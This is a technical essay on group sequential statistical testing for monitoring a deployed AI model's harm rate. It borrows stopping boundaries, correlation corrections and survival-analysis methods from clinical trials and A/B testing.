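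Strict early thresholds make more sense for stopping on benefit than for stopping on harm. A trial that ends early for apparent benefit has to persuade doctors who were not involved, and it loses the chance to learn about side effects and longer-term results. When early results point to harm, waiting for stronger evidence exposes more patients to a drug that may be hurting them. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, a law firm's summary of a 2024 draft, the US drug regulator notes that thresholds for stopping for harm are usually lower than those for benefit. The protocol *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* also requires less evidence of harm than of benefit, because patient safety comes first.

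Some trials, however, require strong evidence of harm. *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, a protocol for a cardiac arrest trial, required a one-sided p-value below 0.0005 at its single formal analysis for harm, although the investigators also monitored individual adverse events throughout.

For the assistant, clearance is the equivalent of benefit, because it lets the company stop checking or release the model more widely. It would be reasonable to use Pocock's boundary for alarms and O'Brien–Fleming's for clearance. Then 31 harmful conversations in the first batch would be enough to raise an alarm. Even a first batch with no harmful conversations could not clear the model, because clearance requires at least 21 fewer than expected and only 20 were expected. The model could be cleared at the second look at the earliest, if 19 or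 fewer of the 4,000 conversations were harmful.

Pocock's shape requires a larger maximum sample, which can be costly in a trial. In *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, a redesign of a completed myeloma trial needed 838 patients with a Pocock spending function and 702 with an O'Brien–Fleming one. Extra conversations usually cost an AI developer less than extra patients cost a trial, so the developer can more easily accept a larger maximum sample in exchange for early detection.

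### Harms too rare for the normal curve

At a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 2,000 conversations contains 0.2 harmful ones on average. Most batches contain none, and a single case raises Z to 1.8, so the normal curve describes the count poorly.

Even with larger batches, the normal approximation can understate the false-alarm rate. Suppose the company grades 10,000 conversations per batch, for 50,000 over five looks, so that a model at tolerance produces one harmful conversation per batch on average. With Pocock's critical value of 2.41, the company raises an alarm if the cumulative count reaches 4, 6, 8, 9 or 11 at the five looks respectively. The total false-alarm rate is 4.7%, compared with 2.5% under the normal approximation. At the first look, the chance of four or more harmful conversations is 1.9%, compared with the 0.79% allowed by Pocock's plan.

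The same recursion gives an exact boundary when binomial probabilities replace the normal curve. Counts are whole numbers, so the company cannot hit 2.5% exactly and has to look for a set of thresholds that stays just below it, such as 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11.

| Look | Conversations | Expected harmful at 1 in 10,000 | Alarm count from the normal curve | Alarm count from an exact boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
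| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Total false-alarm rate | | | 4.7% | 2.4% |

The exact boundary controls false alarms, but with too little data the plan can still miss a rate above the tolerance. If the true rate were 2 in 10,000, twice the tolerance, this plan would raise an alarm only 46% of the time, even after 50,000 conversations.

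Clearing a model is even harder. Kaur calculates that a model with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 will produce no harmful output in 10,000 independent trials 36.8% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 29,956 clean trials, and bringing it below the 2.5% used here takes about 36,900. These figures are for a single test, and a plan that allowed clearance at several looks would need more trials. Williams and colleagues tested about 700,000 samples for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. If no new kind appeared ten or more times, they would rule out rates above 2.86 per 100,000. At that rate, they would expect 20 cases of a given kind and have about a 0.5% chance of seeing fewer than ten, so they could allow for up to ten new kinds within a total error of 5%. The rule also assumed that their search would find every kind common enough to matter.

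The grader's mistakes can swamp a rare harm. Feng and colleagues give the rate at which a grader will flag responses as

flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Take a grader that catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, it will flag about 109 conversations in every 100,000, and only nine of them will be harmful. The first batch of 10,000 would contain about 11 flagged conversations, well past the alarm count of five. The company therefore has to decide whether it is testing the flagged rate or the harm rate. If people review every flagged conversation, it can count confirmed harms, at the cost of waiting for the reviewers. Otherwise it needs a new tolerance for the flagged rate.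 Feng and colleagues estimate the grader's two rates from a small set of human labels, and they make the threshold stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates.

### Labels that arrive after the look

Human review takes time, so some of the latest batch may still be unlabelled when the company takes a look. The simplest rule is to calculate Z and the information fraction from labelled conversations only, which works if the unlabelled ones are a random selection. Often they will not be. If an automatic grader passes harmless conversations at once and sends suspicious ones to a reviewer, the labelled data will contain too few harms. Alarms will then come late, and a clearance test will clear models too easily. The company can avoid this by leaving each day's sample out of the analysis until every conversation in it has a label.

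Even a random delay in labeling can reverse a result. Suppose that at the third look the company has labels for 5,600 of 6,000 conversations, and 76 are harmful. Z is 2.69, above Pocock's boundary of 2.41, so the company raises the alarm. The last 400 labels add only two harmful conversations, and Z falls to 2.34, below the boundary.

The false-alarm guarantee covers the first crossing, so the company may let the alarm stand. It may also decide in advance to confirm each alarm with the late labels, which can only lower the false-alarm rate but also takes away some of the test's power. If late labels push a result over the boundary when it had not raised an alarm before, raising one now amounts to another look, and the plan has to allow for the error that look adds.

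Trials face the same problem when patients have enrolled but their outcomes are not yet known. *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses* compares an ordinary design with two that allow for late outcomes. It finds smaller differences in power under O'Brien–Fleming-type boundaries than under Pocock-type ones, because trials using O'Brien–Fleming-type boundaries rarely stop early. According to *ICH Adaptive designs for clinical trials E20*, a set of notes on draft international guidance, a trial should report its result twice, once with the data that triggered the decision and once with the data that arrived afterwards, and explain any contradiction between the two.

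### Early stopping in existing AI evaluations

Arviv and colleagues at IBM tested their Pocock-based framework on a leaderboard that spans 31 benchmarks, although they list only six datasets for the experiments, with about 14,400 examples in all. The evaluation starts with 600 examples and adds 100 at a time. After each addition, the trial-design software supplies an adjusted confidence interval, and the evaluation stops when the interval meets the user's rule. A model's score is the unweighted average of its dataset scores, so small and variable datasets contribute much of the uncertainty.

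The 80% saving assumes that the evaluator accepts a margin of 2.5 points either way. A margin of 3 points requires about 15% of the examples, 2 points about 30%, and 1.5 points about half. These margins are adequate for a benchmark score of 70 out of 100. But for a harm rate near 1%, a margin of 2.5 points would give an interval from zero to 3.5%, which covers both a very safe model and one with more than three times the tolerated harm rate.

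The framework also compares models in pairs. In 1,000 comparisons among the top 50 models, it separated 76% of pairs with 95% confidence, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. Pairs more than two points apart usually needed less than 40% of the data. Arviv and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the 95% confidence level applies to each pair, not to a whole ranking.

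They also remark that a user can in principle "stop for any reason" and keep the statistical guarantees. Within limits, this is compatible with their requirement that the number of looks be fixed in advance. Pocock's critical value keeps the chance that any of the planned intervals misses the true score at 5% or less. When all the planned intervals contain the true score, the one at which the user stops does too, whatever the reason for stopping. Giving up early doesn't create false positives either. In simulations of two-group comparisons, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that stopping for futility (because a positive result looked unlikely) without any adjustment pushed the type I error below its 5% target and reduced power considerably. Stopping as soon as an unadjusted test showed a difference pushed the error above 8% with two looks and to about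 11% with four.

The plan lets the company stop early but not add looks after the last planned one. If the company used Pocock's threshold of 2.41 for five looks and then added five more batches of the same size, the chance of a false alarm would rise from 2.5% to about 3.6%. Anyone who expects to need more looks should instead choose a spending function in advance. This still requires keeping to a planned maximum amount of information, which is hard to set for a service with no end date.

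*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does not use a null hypothesis. After each group of results, a Bayesian model calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability (97% by default) if the model and its prior assumptions are right. Sampling stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, by default five percentage points, or when it has stopped shrinking. In nine test settings of about 2,000 trials each, the tool reduced the number of trials by 57% to 97%, and the scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average.

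optstop guarantees the width of the interval, but not how often such intervals contain the true value. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained it only about 80% of the time. If a company raised an alarm whenever the whole interval lay above 1%, it could not use the method to determine how often an acceptable model would trigger the alarm.

AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which describes the institute's tool optstop, warns that stopping is most dangerous when the purpose of a test may be to find a single rare success. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. In an experiment on synthetic data with an actual rate of 0.65%, sampling without this safeguard stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, while sampling with it continued to 910 trials and gave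 an estimate of 0.8%. But the experiment applied the safeguard to estimates below 10%. Under the default threshold of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% would be too high to trigger it. Optstop cannot estimate a rate as low as 1 in 10,000, because its model for yes-or-no outcomes does not let the rate for any test item fall below 0.25%.

Both tools make it cheaper to evaluate a fixed model on a fixed set of questions, but neither was built to monitor a deployment. Pilditch requires results that would be equally plausible in any order, and notes that a change in the model during the evaluation is one way to violate this condition. Arviv and colleagues require independent observations. An evaluator running a benchmark can largely meet either requirement by shuffling the questions. A company monitoring a deployment can't do this because it doesn't control the order in which users arrive.

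## What happens when successive evaluation batches are correlated?

The false-alarm rates so far assume that each batch consists of new conversations, independent of earlier ones. But a company may reuse its prompts, sample some of the same users every week, or score every batch with the same grader. Because of the resulting correlation, the company may use the wrong variance, the wrong correlations between looks, or both. Some correlated batches, though, cause no problems once the company uses the right variance.

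### What batches have in common

| Source of correlation | What the batches share | Effect on the measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reused prompts | The luck of which prompts the company drew | Random error in a claim about all prompts, none in a claim about those prompts |
| Families of paraphrases | The riskiness of the original prompt | Random error |
| Returning users | Their habits and topics | Random error, or a fixed bias if the sampling favours some users |
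| Automated grader | The same mistakes | Fixed bias |
| Shared baseline sample | The sampling error in the rate used for comparison | Random error |
| Overlapping time windows | Some of the same conversations | No added error, but different correlations between looks |

If the company repeated the set-up, for example by drawing new prompts, a random error would vary and average zero over many repetitions, while a fixed bias would stay the same. The random error has a variance, so a test can allow for it.

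If the true harm rate is exactly 1%, a grader that catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 2 in every 1,000 harmless ones will flag 1.1% of conversations. A single one-sided test at the 2.5% level would then raise a false alarm about 18% of the time after 10,000 conversations, and 59% of the time after 50,000. More data makes this worse because the estimate's standard deviation shrinks while the bias stays the same. No boundary corrects the bias, since all boundaries are derived for estimates centred on the true rate.

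*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of bias is positive at low harm rates and negative at high ones. For this grader, the two kinds of mistake cancel at a harm rate of about 2%, and above that it would understate the harm. Lee and colleagues correct the bias by estimating the grader's error rates from a human-labelled calibration set, but those estimates have errors too. With 5,000 harmless and 100 harmful conversations in the calibration set, their formula puts the standard deviation of the resulting error in the corrected harm rate at about 0.08 percentage points, however many conversations the grader scores. Calibration therefore replaces a fixed bias with a random error that all the batches share.

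### An error that every batch shares

A baseline sample has the same effect. Suppose the company replaces its fixed tolerance of 1% with a requirement that the new assistant be no more harmful than the old one. It measured the old assistant once, on 20,000 conversations, and found 200 harmful ones. If the old assistant's true rate is 1%, that measurement has a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points. If it came out too low by chance, the new assistant will look too harmful by the same amount in every batch.

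Let Y_k be the harm rate in batch k minus the measured baseline rate. Then

Y_k = θ + a + e_k

where θ is the true difference between the two assistants, a is the shared error, with variance τ², and e_k is the batch's own sampling error, with variance σ². The errors are independent of one another. A baseline sample ten times as large as a batch makes τ² one tenth of σ².

Any two batches have a covariance of τ², because both contain a. A high first batch makes a high second batch more likely, so the raw sum Y_1 + … + Y_k does not have independent increments. That seems to rule out the standard boundaries. The company's estimate at look k, however, is the average of the batches so far, θ̂_k, and its variance is

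Var(θ̂_k) = τ² + σ²/k

since averaging reduces the batches' own errors but not the shared one. For an earlier look j, the two averages have the whole of a in common, plus the sampling errors of the first j batches. Each of those errors has a weight of 1/j in one average and 1/k in the other, so together they contribute j × σ²/(jk), or σ²/k. Therefore

Cov(θ̂_j, θ̂_k) = τ² + σ²/k = Var(θ̂_k)

This is the third form of independent increments given earlier. The standard boundaries still hold, provided that the company calculates the information from the true variance:

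I_k = 1 / (τ² + σ²/k)

The score, θ̂_k × I_k, has independent increments. It equals the raw sum divided by σ² + kτ², which grows with each batch. Each new batch therefore adds its own result and shrinks the contribution of the earlier ones, which exactly offsets the correlation. The efficiency theorem leads to the same conclusion, because no other weighting of these interchangeable batches would give a more precise estimate than a plain average.

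Information cannot exceed 1/τ². With this baseline, even an unlimited number of new conversations would provide only as much information as comparing 20,000 conversations with a known rate. The five batches provide the equivalent of 6,700, and the information fractions at the five looks are 0.27, 0.50, 0.69, 0.86 and 1 instead of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A single test after the fifth batch would detect a true rate of 1.3% about 68% of the time, compared with a little over 80% when the tolerance was a fixed number. If the baseline sample had contained only 2,500 conversations, the chance of detecting that rate would stay below a third however much data the company collected.

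The company has to get τ² from outside the batches, and can calculate it from the size of the baseline sample or the calibration set. It cannot estimate τ² from how much the batch results vary, because the shared error shifts them all by the same amount, so they can agree closely even when they are all wrong.

Allowing for τ² also controls the false-alarm rate only on average over the baselines the company might have drawn, and it has drawn just one. If that baseline is two standard deviations too low, a correctly calculated single test at the fifth look, with a nominal rate of 2.5%, has a 16% chance of a false alarm. Every other model the company compares with the same baseline has the same raised risk, so false alarms will tend to occur together.

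### Leaving the shared error out

It is easy to treat the measured baseline of 1% as exact by mistake. The analysis then assumes a variance of σ²/k, while the true variance is τ² + σ²/k. If τ² is one tenth of σ², the true variance at look 5 is 1.5 times the assumed one. A single two-sided test at that look, with a nominal level of 5%, rejects a true null hypothesis 11% of the time.

| Look | True variance divided by assumed variance | Actual error of a single two-sided 5% test | Conversations assumed | Conversations' worth of information |
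|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 6% | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 11% | 10,000 | 6,700 |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | 40,000 | 13,300 |
| 50 | 6 | 42% | 100,000 | 16,700 |

Pocock's boundary does not protect against this. As a one-sided alarm over five looks, it would have a total false-alarm rate of about 4.6% instead of 2.5%. The excess also grows with the length of the evaluation, because the assumed variance goes to zero while the true variance levels off at τ². An error of 0.07 percentage points hardly matters in one batch of 2,000 conversations, but after a year of weekly batches it is the largest part of the uncertainty.

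### Reused prompts

Many safety evaluations run the same prompts at every look. Whether this matters depends on what the company wants to claim.

Suppose 2% of the prompts users might send are risky, and the assistant gives a harmful reply to a risky prompt half the time and never to any other prompt. Its overall harm rate is then 1%. The company draws 2,000 prompts at random and runs the same 2,000 at each of five looks. On average, 40 of the prompts will be risky, but it might well draw 52. Every batch would then produce about 26 harmful replies instead of 20. By the fifth look the total would be around 130, for a Z of 3.0, and the company would raise an alarm about a model whose overall rate is within tolerance.

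If the claim concerns all prompts, the shared-error model applies again, and the shared error is the difference between the average risk of the chosen prompts and the average risk of all prompts. In this example τ² is almost as large as σ². The true variance at look 5 is three times what the company would calculate for 10,000 fresh conversations, and a single two-sided 5% test would err 26% of the time. The company's 2,000 prompts can never provide more information than about 4,000 fresh prompts, however often it repeats the evaluation.

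If the claim is only about those 2,000 prompts, reusing them is harmless. The only uncertainty then comes from randomness in the model's replies, which is new at each look, so the increments are independent. The usual binomial variance is too large here by a factor of two, because it includes the variation between prompts, so a nominal 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis only 0.6% of the time. This narrower claim suits a regression check of whether the model still handles a fixed list of dangerous requests, but it gives little information about how often users will get a harmful reply.

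*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between performance on a benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy) and performance on all similar questions (generalized accuracy). NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, adds that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Its example compares models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that even intervals corrected for the grader extend beyond the tested questions only if those questions are representative of a wider population. It does not cover dependent test inputs.

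Repeating a prompt reduces the part of the error that comes from random replies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case in which each question's chance of a correct answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking six times cuts it by five ninths, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

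### Paraphrases and clustered standard errors

An evaluator can write ten versions of one dangerous request and count them as ten prompts. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse most of the others, so the ten results contain less information than ten unrelated ones. The usual measure of the loss is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives as

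design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between two members. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times what it would be for unrelated prompts, and a batch of 2,000 is worth about 1,050.

Clustered standard errors correct for this without requiring a value for ρ. For every pair of results in the same family (or cluster), the formula multiplies one result's deviation from the overall average by the other's. Miller's version adds all these products to the ordinary variance:

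SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here n is the total number of results, s_i and s_j are two different results from one cluster, and s̄ is the overall average. If results within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel on average. If they always agree, each cluster counts as one observation.

Accounting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Using an Anthropic model's results on DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with clustering, compared with 0.44 without it. A nominal 5% test that used the smaller figure would reject a true null hypothesis about half the time. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the unclustered one on MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in many languages, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H. An evaluator cannot guess the size of the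 correction from the number of questions per cluster alone.

For repeated looks, it also matters whether a cluster spans several batches. If each batch contains its own families of paraphrases, the batches are still independent, and the company only needs a larger σ². If the same families return in every batch, each family's results from all batches so far belong in one cluster. Calculating a clustered error within each batch and then combining the batches as if they were independent would miss the variation they share. The same applies to users who appear in more than one batch. Xie similarly proposes analysing a deployed model's whole history of interactions instead of single prompts and responses.

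The method needs many clusters. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, nominal 5% tests have actual error rates of 8% to 12%. A single grader or baseline that affects the whole evaluation counts as one cluster, so clustering cannot detect its error.

### When the correlations between looks are wrong

Suppose now that the company has the variance right at each look but the wrong correlations between looks. Slepian's inequality, a 1962 result about jointly normal variables, often shows which way the false-alarm rate will go. As Dey and Bhandari (2021), in *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal*, state it, raising the correlations while leaving the variances alone can only raise the chance that every variable stays below its limit. For a one-sided alarm, this means:

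- If every true correlation is at least as high as the assumed one, the boundary is too strict, or at worst exact.
- If every true correlation is at most as high as the assumed one, the boundary is too lax, or at best exact.
- If some are higher and others lower, the inequality does not give an answer.

Testing each batch alone is a common way to make the boundary too lax. A company might do this to get a fresh verdict each month, but still use the critical value of 2.41 from Pocock's five-look plan. Pocock chose that value for cumulative data. Separate batches are unrelated, so the one-sided alarm has the 3.9% error given earlier for unrelated looks, and the two-sided test has a total error of 1 − (1 − 0.0158)⁵, or 7.7%, instead of 5%. Raising the critical value to 2.57 would fix the one-sided alarm.

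A moving window is an intermediate case. If the company always tests the latest two batches together, each window shares one batch with the next and none with later ones. The correlation is 0.5 between adjacent full windows and zero between more distant ones, while the five-look plan assumes correlations of 0.45 to 0.89. No true correlation is higher than the one assumed for the same pair of looks, so by Slepian's inequality the boundary is too lax, and the total one-sided error is about 3.4%. Information also stops growing once the window is full, because each new batch replaces an old one, so a planned maximum no longer applies.

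Inefficient weighting can make the boundary too strict or too lax. The true correlation between two looks is higher than the standard formula √(I_j/I_k) exactly when Cov(θ̂_j, θ̂_k) is larger than Var(θ̂_k). This happens if the later estimate gives the earlier data too much weight, so that shifting some weight to the new data would reduce its variance. The boundary is then too strict. In the earlier example, which used a plain average of a small first batch and a large second one, the true correlation was 0.89 and the assumed one was 0.56. An average that favours recent batches gives old data too little weight, which lowers the correlation and makes the boundary too lax.

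When each batch resembles the one before it, the standard formula understates some correlations between looks and overstates others. Such serial correlation might arise if a news event led users to ask about weapons for a few weeks. Suppose the errors of neighbouring batches have a correlation of 0.5, and those of batches two apart 0.25. With the true variances, the formula gives a correlation of 0.90 between looks 2 and 3, where the actual value is 0.92, and 0.78 between looks 1 and 3, where the actual value is 0.75. Slepian's inequality does not determine which effect is larger, but both are small. The variance is a much bigger concern, because by the third look it is 1.8 times what it would be for independent batches.

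### Measuring the same users repeatedly

Online companies face these problems in A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. The music service Spotify updates its results as users accumulate days of listening, so each user contributes many measurements. Ankargren, Frånberg and Schultzberg (2023), in *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)*, found that updating results this way can increase false positives even with a group sequential test. They call this the "peeking problem 2.0" because the analyst looks at a user's results before that user's measurements are complete.

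Ankargren and colleagues simulated experiments with up to 20 measurements per user and a nominal 5% error. New users joined gradually, and the test was repeated after each round of measurements. One method treated all the measurements as independent. It kept the error at 5% when a user's measurements were unrelated, but when neighbouring measurements had a correlation of 0.5, it used the wrong variance and the error rose.

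A second method averaged each user's measurements so far and counted each user once, which seems a sensible way to avoid that mistake. Its false positive rate rose with the number of measurements per user, and it rose more when those measurements were unrelated than when they were correlated. The correlation between looks explains why. Suppose equal numbers of users join before the first and second looks. The standard formula, counting users, gives a correlation of 0.71 between the two looks. If each user's measurements are unrelated, the true correlation is only 0.41, because a second measurement changes the original users' averages a good deal. It rises to 0.57 if the measurements have a correlation of 0.5, and reaches the assumed 0.71 only if they never change. When the true correlation is lower than the assumed one, the boundary is too lax, and the gap is widest for unrelated measurements.

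In a safety evaluation, the equivalent of this second method would be tracking the share of each user's conversations that have been harmful so far. Measuring every user over the same fixed period, such as the first seven days, avoids the problem because each user enters the analysis once, with a result that does not change. However, the company has to wait a week for its first result and discards everything that happens after day seven.

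Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* repeated the simulation with three methods that account for the correlation within users. Two used clustered standard errors, and the third, generalised least squares, built the correlation into the estimate. All three kept the false positive rate at about 5%. Spotify states that all three have independent increments, but this is doubtful for the simplest one, which gives every measurement equal weight. In the two-look example with a correlation of 0.5 between a user's measurements, that method gives too much weight to the original users. The true correlation between looks is 0.75, but the standard formula gives 0.67. This makes the boundary slightly too strict, so it would not cause extra false positives. With 1,000 simulated experiments per setting, Spotify also could not have detected a departure from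 5% much smaller than 1.4 percentage points.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has the same difficulty with returning users. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, explain that an extra day of data from the same people reduces the standard error less than a day of fresh users would. They estimated the correlations between days from A/A tests, in which both groups receive the same product, and used them to replace the number of days t with an effective number:

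n_eff(t) = t² / (sum of the correlations between all pairs of days up to t, counting each day with itself)

If every pair of days had a correlation of 0.1, 14 days of data would carry about as much information as six independent days. Perini and colleagues chose their stopping thresholds by simulating about 100,000 experiments with the estimated correlations. On roughly 2,000 real experiments, the false positive rate was consistent with their target of 10%. Even with the correct variance, their boundary formula assumes independent increments, so the simulation is an important safeguard. They do not report how high the false positive rate would have been without the correction.

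Medical statisticians worked on repeated measurements decades earlier. The review by Kim and Tsiatis shows that whether a statistic has independent increments depends on how it weights each patient's measurements. The statistics published by Armitage and colleagues (1985), Geary (1988), and Wei, Su and Lachin (1990) all had correlated increments. Wei and colleagues weighted a patient's measurements as if they were independent, as Spotify's simplest method does. Later methods that used the correct covariance between those measurements had independent increments.

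That covariance is hard to get right when the statistic combines different kinds of data. In *Joint modelling of longitudinal and time-to-event data*, Burdon, Hampson and Jennison (2022) analysed survival together with repeated measurements of a biomarker that helps predict it. In some scenarios, this made a trial up to 1.7 times as efficient as one that ignored the biomarker. They derived the joint distribution of the estimates across looks for their method rather than assuming the standard correlations.

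Van Lancker, Betz and Rosenblum (2022), in *Combining Covariate Adjustment with Group Sequential, Information Adaptive Designs*, describe a similar risk in trials that use patients' characteristics to make the estimate more precise. If the adjustment model is wrong and the analysis includes patients whose outcomes are not yet known, the estimates can lose their independent increments. A company would run the same risk if it used an automatic grader's scores to predict labels that human reviewers had not yet supplied. When those labels arrived, the company would replace its predictions for conversations it had already counted, and any systematic mistake in the predictions would make the change in its estimate correlate with the earlier result.

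## What happens when relative harm changes with exposure?

The tests so far treat each conversation as a single yes-or-no outcome, whatever its length. But a model has more chances to do harm in twenty turns than in two, and an agent has more chances in a year of use than in a week. A new model may also be as safe as the old one at first and much worse later. Statisticians call this pattern non-proportional hazards. It does not raise the false-alarm rate of a group sequential logrank test, the standard test for time-to-event data. But it makes harm harder to detect and can lead a company to clear a model too early. Independent increments become a problem when the analyst responds by switching to certain other statistics.

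### Exposure, hazard and censoring

Exposure time is how long a case has been at risk of harm. The unit could be a turn for a chatbot, a step for an agent, or a day of use for an account. The clock starts at zero for each case, so the first day of use falls in March for one account and in June for another. Looks happen on calendar dates, so a single look covers cases with very different amounts of exposure.

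The hazard at a given turn is the share of conversations that have their first harmful reply at that turn, among those that reached it without one. If the hazard is 2% at each of three turns, the chance of getting through all three without a harmful reply is 0.98³, or 94.1%.

A case is censored if observation ends before any harm has occurred, because the user left or an interim analysis took place first. The usual methods count a censored case as at risk until observation ends and ignore it afterwards. This is valid if censored cases would have had the same later risk as cases that remain under observation. This assumption may fail if users give up after a refusal, because the conversations that continue would then be the ones in which the model was already complying.

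### The logrank test on two models

Suppose the company randomly assigns 1,000 conversations to its old model and 1,000 to a new one, and records the first harmful reply in each.

| Turn | At risk, old | At risk, new | First harms, old | First harms, new | Expected for new if hazards are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 8 | 18 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 200 | 300 | 4 | 18 | 13.2 |
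| Total | | | 32 | 56 | 48.8 |

At turn 2, the new model has 600 of the 1,000 conversations still at risk, so with equal hazards it should produce 60% of the 26 harms, or 15.6. The logrank test adds up the observed harms minus the expected ones over all turns, which gives a surplus of 7.2. Magirr and Jiménez (2021), in *Designing Group Sequential Clinical Trials When a Delayed Effect Is Anticipated*, give the variance of this surplus as

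V = Σ n_old × n_new × d × (n − d) / (n² × (n − 1))

where n is the total number at risk at a turn and d is the number of first harms there. The sum is 20.9, so Z is 7.2/√20.9, or 1.57.

Comparing the plain totals, 5.6% of conversations against 3.2%, would have given a Z of 2.62. Part of that difference arises because the new model's conversations lasted longer, so they had more turns in which to go wrong. The logrank test accounts for this by comparing only conversations that have reached the same turn.

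Hazards are proportional if the ratio between them is the same at every exposure. Here the old model's hazard stays at 2% while the new model's rises from 2% to 3% to 6%. The ratio rises from 1 to 1.5 to 3, so the hazards are not proportional. Hazards can change with exposure and still be proportional. For example, if one model has hazards of 2%, 4% and 1% and another has 3%, 6% and 1.5%, their hazards are proportional because the ratio is always 1.5.

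### Why the false-alarm rate is unaffected

The null hypothesis of the logrank test is that the two models have equal hazards at every exposure. If that is true, the hazard ratio is always 1 and the hazards are proportional. Non-proportional hazards can occur only when the null hypothesis is false, so they cannot cause a false rejection.

The shared hazard can also have any shape without affecting independent increments. Suppose a first harm occurs at turn 2, when 400 old-model and 600 new-model conversations are at risk. If the hazards are equal, the harm has a 60% chance of coming from the new model, whether earlier turns produced more or fewer new-model harms than expected. The observed count minus the expected count therefore averages zero for each new harm, given everything that came before, so the increments are uncorrelated with the earlier total.

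Cases start on different dates, so more of them reach each level of exposure between looks. This slightly changes the expected counts for harms already in the data. In a large randomised comparison, the new model's share of the cases at risk at a given exposure settles at the same value at every look, and this change disappears. In Tsiatis and Davidian's simulation with five looks, the logrank test rejected a true null hypothesis 4.9% of the time, against an intended 5%.

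This guarantee holds only under the null hypothesis of equal hazards. A company might instead want to know whether the new model causes more harm in total by the end of a conversation. If the hazards cross, with one model worse early and the other worse late, the result of the logrank test can differ from that of a comparison of total harm.

### What it costs

The first problem is a loss of power. In *Group Sequential Design for Non-Proportional Hazards*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculated the power of several tests in a trial with 698 patients and three years of follow-up, and confirmed the results with a million simulations of each case. Two-year survival was always 35% on the new drug and 25% on the old one, but the timing of the benefit varied. The logrank test had 87.5% power with proportional hazards, 80.4% if the benefit took three months to appear, and 72.4% if it took six.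 If the new drug was worse for the first three months and better afterwards, power fell to 69.1%. Harm that appears late weakens an alarm test in the same way, because the early exposures add noise but no evidence of the harm.

The estimated hazard ratio also depends on the length of follow-up. Zhao and colleagues describe a drug that has no effect for four months and then cuts the hazard by 40%. The average hazard ratio would be 0.84 after 12 months of the trial, 0.74 after 20, 0.70 after 28 and 0.68 after 36. In the two-model table, the ratio estimated from observed and expected counts is 1.0 using only the first turn, 1.16 using two turns and 1.41 using all three. A company that reports "41% more harmful" therefore also needs to state the number of turns.

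The main safety risk is that an early look can clear a model whose harm comes late. Suppose the company runs an agent service and tolerates first harms in 1% of accounts per month. At the start of each month, 2,000 accounts join, and all of them stay. The agent's true hazard is 0.4% in an account's first month, 1% in its second, and 2% in every later month. Over five months, an account's average hazard is about 1.5% per month, well above the tolerance. The table gives the average result at each monthly look, ignoring the few accounts that leave the at-risk group after a harm.

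| Look | Account-months so far | Expected first harms at 1% | Average first harms | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 20 | 8 | −2.70 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 60 | 36 | −3.11 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 120 | 104 | −1.47 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 200 | 212 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 30,000 | 300 | 360 | 3.48 |

With a Pocock-type spending function, a clearance test would need a Z below −2.78 at the first look or −2.57 at the second, so the company would probably clear the agent within two months. If it kept monitoring, the agent would usually trigger an alarm by the fifth look. With an O'Brien–Fleming-type function, the test would need a Z below −4.9 at the second look or −3.4 at the third, and the company would probably not clear the agent at all. The stricter boundary helps here, but no boundary shape can make up for the lack of accounts in their third month at the first look.

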